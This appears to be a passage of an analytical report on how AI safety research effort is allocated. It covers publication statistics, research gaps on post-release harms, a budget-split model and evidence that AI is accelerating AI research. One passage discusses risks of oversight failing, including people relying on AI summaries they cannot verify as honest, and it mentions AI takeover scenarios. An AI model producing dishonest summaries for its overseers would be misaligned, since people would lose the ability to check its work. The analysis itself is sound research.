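The review listed about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Its *Methodology* page attributes the latest rise to a more thorough search and to growth in the field, which it estimates at around 20% a year. Growth at that rate would have raised the total from 300 to only about 360, so the more thorough search probably explains most of the increase. The team also reorganised its categories between the two latest editions.

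The review deliberately leaves out most work on misuse, policy and society's resilience, so the small number of entries on persuasion does not necessarily mean there is a gap in research. The lists also contain some mistakes. A reader from AE Studio, one of the groups covered, reported that three entries had working links but titles that did not exist, and suspected that an AI model had made the titles up.

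A separate team had an AI model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety research. The share classed as safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by training models to behave as intended, with 457. Tests for dangerous abilities had 55 papers, policy and governance 26, forecasting and strategy eight, and biological risk three. These counts show what machine-learning researchers tend to choose when they work on safety. Biologists and political scientists mostly publish elsewhere, so the low numbers don't mean that nobody studies their subjects.

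The growth also came mainly from outside the organisations set up for AI safety. Those organisations and their funders were involved in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 from 2026 that the team could check. Most of the newer authors may have little connection with funders or career advisers who worry about an intelligence explosion.

These figures also cast doubt on the AI Futures Project's claim that papers on bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. Safety papers make up 8.3% of the programme, so ten times as many fairness papers would make up 83%. The claim could be true only if catastrophic misalignment is a much narrower category than safety, whose 2,328 papers include subjects such as resistance to jailbreaks.

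### Research on harms after release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines how often researchers study AI in actual use. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI or at six leading American universities. An AI model classed 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability.

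The team then searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and effects. For example, it classed papers that mentioned "phishing" or "disinformation" under misinformation, and those that mentioned "persuasion", "addictive" or "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to flatter its users) under behaviour. It divided credit for papers by several institutions in proportion to their authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

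About 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' covered any of these subjects. These are shares of all their generative AI papers, not just those on safety. The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies, so the next table converts some of the counts to rates.

| Subject | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 14.8 | 8 | 5.2 |
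| Medical uses | 53 | 14.8 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Financial uses | 36 | 10.1 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Effects on people's behaviour | 16 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 7.8 | 24 | 15.7 |

Strauss and colleagues found that company researchers wrote about misinformation roughly a third as often as academics did, but wrote about accuracy twice as often. The two groups wrote about effects on behaviour about equally often, and neither had published papers on addiction to AI or relationships with it. Company research had increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while research on bias had declined.

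Keyword searches can include irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones. A search for "financial" would include a paper on a better stock-market model, and only 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research. The search would miss a study of "influence operations" that used none of the chosen words. It also had no category for biological weapons. The researchers who ran it work at a project that campaigns for AI companies to disclose more, and their main recommendation is to give outsiders access to data on how people use AI. That is a reason to examine their explanation of the gap carefully, though it doesn't undermine the counts.

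### Three explanations for the gap

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology. They argue that research on alignment and testing grew out of a philosophy that treats the model itself as the source of danger and puts speculative disasters ahead of immediate harms. Their data can't separate the two causes. The data also end in March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* appeared and before most of the companies' announcements about automating research. The paper is therefore at most evidence about an older concern with existential risk.

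If the focus on automated AI research caused the gap, research on persuasion and other harms should have weakened after 2024, especially in organisations that adopted that focus. To test this, someone could repeat the same word search on papers from April 2025 onwards and compare companies that track self-improvement with those that do not. Dated staff records would be better evidence, because they could show whether persuasion researchers moved to teams that test models on AI research. AISI is a counterexample, since it studied persuasion and automated AI research at the same time.

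If commercial interest shaped research instead, companies would study problems that put off customers and avoid those that mainly hurt other people or invite lawsuits. The figures on accuracy and misinformation fit this well. A customer who gets a wrong answer may cancel a subscription, whereas the victim of a phishing email may never have used the product. Concern about existential risk doesn't explain why companies publish twice as much as universities, relative to their size, on an everyday problem like accuracy. But the company counts are small, so a few misclassified papers could change the rates noticeably.

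Companies may also study a harm and keep the results to themselves. They hold the records of how people use their models, and those records could help someone sue them. If outside researchers got access to the data and soon published much more on addiction or manipulation, that would suggest secrecy was a large part of why so little had been published before. Anthropic's study of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations shows how much a company can learn from such records.

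The remaining explanation is a shortage of people with the right skills. Machine-learning researchers know how to train and test models and examine their internal workings, but few know how to run a field experiment on voters or interview officials about who really makes decisions. This fits the hundreds of conference papers on interpretability and the handful on policy. It would also explain why universities devoted only 6% of their generative AI papers to the subjects in the word search, even though they don't sell chatbots.

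Recruitment records could test whether a shortage of people limits work on persuasion and gradual disempowerment. If employers advertised well-paid jobs in these areas and couldn't fill them, the shortage would be real. If they turned away many qualified applicants, or never advertised the jobs, the cause would be their priorities or budgets. The persuasion experiments suggest that employers could also hire social scientists and pair them with engineers.

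These causes can reinforce one another. A student who hears from career advisers that an intelligence explosion is close may train in machine learning instead of political science, and five years later employers may report a shortage of political scientists. To check whether this happens, researchers could follow people who sought advice from 80,000 Hours shortly before and after its change, record what they studied and which risks they later worked on, and compare them with people who used Probably Good over the same period. The comparison would have to account for people already interested in AI being more likely to choose 80,000 Hours.

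## Was it reasonable to concentrate on automated AI research, given uncertainty about takeoff?

Funders, researchers and career advisers had to set priorities before anyone knew how quickly AI would improve. Whether they were right to favour automated AI research depends on how likely a fast takeoff looked at the time, and on what the same money and people could have achieved elsewhere.

### The case for concentrating

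A fast takeoff would make most other dangers from AI harder to handle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) gives several reasons. The transition may hurt workers more if jobs change faster. Regulators and courts could fall behind, and political leaders could use a temporary gain in power to capture institutions. A company or country with a small technical lead could become much more powerful than its rival. Engineers would have less time to build protections against misaligned AI. So someone who worries most about coups or unemployment still has a reason to work on the speed of AI research.

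Automated research may also be dangerous in itself, because people could not follow it. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 AI researchers that each produce about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time would read about 100 million words a day, around one ten-thousandth of the output. They would have to rely on summaries from other AI systems, and could not easily check whether those summaries were honest.

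Lermen also expects automation to speed up work on capabilities more than work on alignment. A computer can time a program or check whether a cyberattack worked, but there is no agreed test of whether a model is honest. An experiment at Anthropic fits this pattern. The company gave AI agents the alignment problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one reliably. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen a problem with a clear score, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

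Some preparation works only if it starts early. Anthropic wants AI developers to be able to verify that their rivals have slowed down, and notes that comparable systems for checking weapons treaties took decades to build. If takeoff lasts months, there won't be time to build such a system after takeoff begins. If takeoff turns out to be slow, the people who prepared for a fast one can move on to other problems. This comparison favours concentration, but only slightly, because some slow harms, such as workers' loss of bargaining power, also become hard to reverse.

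Few organisations outside AI safety had a reason to prepare for automated AI research. Police forces already deal with fraud and health agencies with disease, but no public body had the job of tracking how fast AI companies improve their own models. Outsiders also lack the evidence to track this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative.

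The argument for concentrating on automated AI research because it was neglected weakened in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Other dangers were neglected too. The specialists surveyed before the 2026 summit on existential risk wanted more work on takeover by people using AI than on takeover by misaligned AI.

### The case for spreading effort

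The first few people to study a danger can usually choose the most useful projects, while people who join later get harder problems or repeat one another's work. Even if automated AI research is the most dangerous pathway, the hundredth person to work on it may do less good than the third person to work on AI propaganda.

Specialists can also all make the same mistake, because many of them follow the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines 37 benchmarks, as Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Cunningham and colleagues use the index to estimate how strongly AI improves itself, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled also draws on it. If the benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work, both estimates will be too high. Adding more forecasters who use the same data would not fix this. Funding some work that doesn't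 depend on the forecast would limit the damage if the forecast is wrong.

Opinions about timing changed sharply within a year. In January 2026, the *AI 2027* team moved its forecasts later. In November, METR's assessment led many people to expect earlier dates, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An organisation that reassigned its staff after each change would finish little of its work.

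Some work is useful however fast AI improves, such as biological defences and protecting models from theft.

Supporters of concentrating on automated AI research can reply that work that helps somewhat in every scenario may still not be enough in the worst one. A stockpile of masks, for example, would do little against an AI that already controlled an army.

### An illustrative model

A small model shows how these arguments combine. Suppose a field divides a fixed budget between work on automated AI research (A) and work on the other risk pathways (B). The weights below represent how much good each kind of work does. They are invented, so the results illustrate the reasoning but don't estimate what anyone should spend.

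| | Weight of work A | Weight of work B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 10 | 3 |
| Slow takeoff | 1 | 5 |

Work on other AI risks would still have some value in a fast takeoff because biological defences, for example, would still help. If takeoff were slow, AI companies would still need outside scrutiny, so work on automated AI research would have a little value.

Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the money for one kind of work adds the same benefit. Going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $20 million to $40 million.

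If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected weight of A is 10p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 9p. The expected weight of B is 3p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 2p. At the best split, the last dollar does equal good in both places, and with logarithmic returns this happens when each kind of work gets money in proportion to its expected weight. A's best share is therefore:

(1 + 9p) / (6 + 7p)

This gives A 28% when p is 0.1, 46% when it is 0.3 and 63% when it is 0.6. A's share reaches 70% when p is about 0.78. Even someone certain of a fast takeoff would give A only 77%, because B still has some value in that case.

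The weights matter as much as the probability. The next table changes one weight at a time.

| Assumption | A's share at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.6 | p needed for a 70% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 28% | 46% | 63% | 0.78 |
| Early work is very effective in a fast takeoff (A's weight is 30, not 10) | 45% | 69% | 83% | 0.32 |
| Early work can change little in a fast takeoff (A's weight is 3, not 10) | 20% | 27% | 37% | Impossible |
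| Half of B's value in a slow takeoff can wait (B's weight is 2.5, not 5) | 43% | 58% | 70% | 0.62 |

Of two people who both put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%, one could therefore want to spend 27% on it and the other 69%, depending on whether they think early work would make much difference. To settle that disagreement, they would need evidence about the work itself, such as whether outside evaluators can detect a dangerous speed-up and whether companies would stop if evaluators found one. Evidence about the speed of AI progress cannot settle it.

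Moderate mistakes do fairly little damage in this model. With the original weights and p at 0.3, giving A 70% of the budget instead of 46% does as much damage as losing 12% of the budget. Giving A 90% does as much damage as losing 46% of it, because B is then so short of money that each missing dollar matters a great deal.

The logarithmic assumption itself favours spreading money across kinds of work, because it makes the first dollars for each kind extremely valuable. Without diminishing returns, the field should spend everything on the kind with the higher expected weight, which would be A once p exceeded about 0.36.

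Work that serves both aims can make the choice less important. If a dollar of joint work does as much good as 50 cents spent on A and 50 cents spent on B, it is no better than splitting the dollar. If it does as much good as 70 cents spent on each, the whole budget should go to joint work at p = 0.3 and p = 0.6. At p = 0.1, about 95% should go to joint work and the rest to B. Real funders would probably run out of good joint projects long before spending that much.

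At p = 0.3, knowing for certain which kind of takeoff was coming would also be worth as much as a 22% larger budget, because the field could choose the best split for that takeoff. No measurement gives certainty, but the size of this gain is a good reason to fund studies of how fast research is going.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more staff or chips. For this to happen, AI must improve algorithms, better algorithms must produce more capable AI, and the gain from each round must at least match the gain from the round before.

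To estimate the threshold, they note that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so a given percentage increase in effort has produced about the same percentage increase in efficiency. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch index, so a 15% increase adds about one point. If one extra point also makes research about 15% more productive, each gain in efficiency leads to another of the same size. If it raises productivity by more than that, progress accelerates.

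The group roughly estimates that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, and a 9% increase per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. The group thinks four is probably too high. If the true factor were two, the increase would be only about 4% per point.

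The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, covering every stage of building a model, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But effort may now be growing much faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months.

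The safest reading is that a self-sustaining loop had probably not begun by September 2026 but was too close to dismiss. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each new point has been growing. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

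The technology writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Naam still expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies, and he admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Both sides have little data, as the size of their disagreement shows.

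Chips may limit the loop even if AI systems become excellent researchers, because extra researchers will achieve little if they have to wait for computers to run their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Both later joined Cunningham's group, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

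*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that AI progress can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the time needed to build each generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first generation took six months and each one after it took half as long as the last, there could be any number of generations within a year. A minimum of one month per generation would make that impossible. But if ability doubled every month, it would still grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so a dangerous takeoff would still be possible.

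People may not be able to recognise the self-improvement loop by watching how fast models improve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. If the number is above one, each improvement leads to a larger improvement in the next cycle, and if it is below one, the effect fades. The number can pass one before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be very fast while the number stays below one, for instance because the researchers were already highly productive. This weakens both the argument that a steady trend means nothing has started and the argument that rapid progress proves an explosion is under way.

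### Has research already accelerated?

Claude did 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, but that share doesn't measure how fast the company improves its models. If all tasks took equally long and Claude did its share instantly, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Anthropic itself points out that the steps in a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go, which is known in computing as Amdahl's law. Once Claude was writing most of the code, the company found that people could not review it quickly enough.

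Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic said in its stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, so it had not yet concluded that it had met it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, judged from that assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

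METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI's help with research was the main cause. But the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

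Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying that a detailed account of the causes could help other companies go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

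If algorithms supply half of all progress, as *AI 2027* assumed, and computing grows as before, algorithmic progress has to triple for the overall pace to double. *AI 2027* expected that tripling in January 2027, so METR's central estimate is slightly ahead of that scenario if AI caused the whole increase. At the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times the previous overall pace, algorithmic progress would be only 1.6 times as fast.

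In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he thinks benchmarks are misleading. He compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about the work AI does inside their companies. He finds that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's tests had predicted. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published anything as detailed.

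METR and Naam could both be right. Anthropic's models may be improving quickly on tasks with clear answers, such as cyberattacks, while AI at OpenAI struggles with messier work.

Anthropic's tests of research judgement are similarly mixed. The company deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. For 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the figure was only about 20%.

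### From faster research to a fast takeoff

AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms without becoming superhuman at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software alongside slow progress in work that a computer cannot easily check.

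In a related argument, Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that general superintelligence may not come soon after AI companies automate AI research, because the companies once sought general intelligence but now concentrate on coding and AI research. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that narrow progress could still spread to other areas if a system working on benchmarks discovered a way for models to learn new tasks from very little data. Even then, the effects might take years to reach most workplaces, as Narayanan expects in *AI as Normal Technology*.

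This affects which forecasts can be used for p in the model. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the probability that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He was not predicting a fast takeoff. If someone accepted 60% for that event and thought there was an even chance that a fast takeoff would follow, p would be 0.3 and A's share would be 46%. Clark also works for a company that benefits when investors expect rapid progress, although he had access to evidence that outsiders lacked.

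In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert answered 20%, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, answered 8%. Using these answers as p would give A 38% and 26% of the budget, respectively. They are imperfect substitutes for p, since a threefold acceleration could fall well short of a fast takeoff, and a fast takeoff could also happen after 2029.

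Lermen cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about timing. Their answers are good evidence that the worry extended beyond a few forecasters, but they don't show how likely a fast takeoff was, since a researcher could consider one unlikely and still rank it among the worst dangers.

### What people could have known in early 2025

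Much of the evidence for a speed-up did not exist when critics say attention shifted. In early 2025, Claude wrote only a small percentage of Anthropic's code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, could complete software tasks that took people about an hour and a half. According to Cunningham and colleagues, estimates of how much AI helped engineers varied, and none clearly showed a benefit. A study later that year found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

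But there were already good reasons for concern. The length of task that models could complete had been doubling about every seven months. Companies had strong commercial reasons to automate their most expensive staff, and OpenAI had treated self-improvement as a possible danger since 2023. Given this evidence, someone could reasonably have put the chance of a fast takeoff at 10 to 30%. With the original weights, A should then get 28 to 46% of the budget, which is a large share for one danger but less than half.

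Several specialists still expected a much smaller effect in 2026. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR reported a doubling.

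These surprises support the people who concentrated early in one respect: they took the possibility seriously before it was obvious. Waiting for clear proof would have left little time to develop ways of measuring the problem. But METR's finding doesn't show that anyone had good grounds for near-certainty in early 2025, and it covers only one company's pace over roughly a year. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but Cunningham and colleagues could not settle whether it will.

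On the evidence available in early 2025, it was reasonable to make automated AI research one of the field's largest subjects. Justifying a 70% share required either a probability of fast takeoff close to 0.8 or strong reasons to think that early work would be exceptionally effective if it happened. The second position is coherent, since the required probability falls to about 0.32 if A's weight is 30, but its supporters had little evidence that evaluations, treaties or alignment research would work that well in a fast takeoff. Funders do not publish their spending by risk pathway, so nobody can say whether the real share was above or below 70%.

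The case for concentration was stronger by November 2026. Someone who raised their estimate of p from 0.2 to 0.5 after reading METR's assessment should raise A's share from 38% to 58%. They could fund much of that increase with new money, without cutting existing work on biological weapons or persuasion. They should be prepared to move some of the money back if the speed-up proves to be limited to tasks that a computer can grade.
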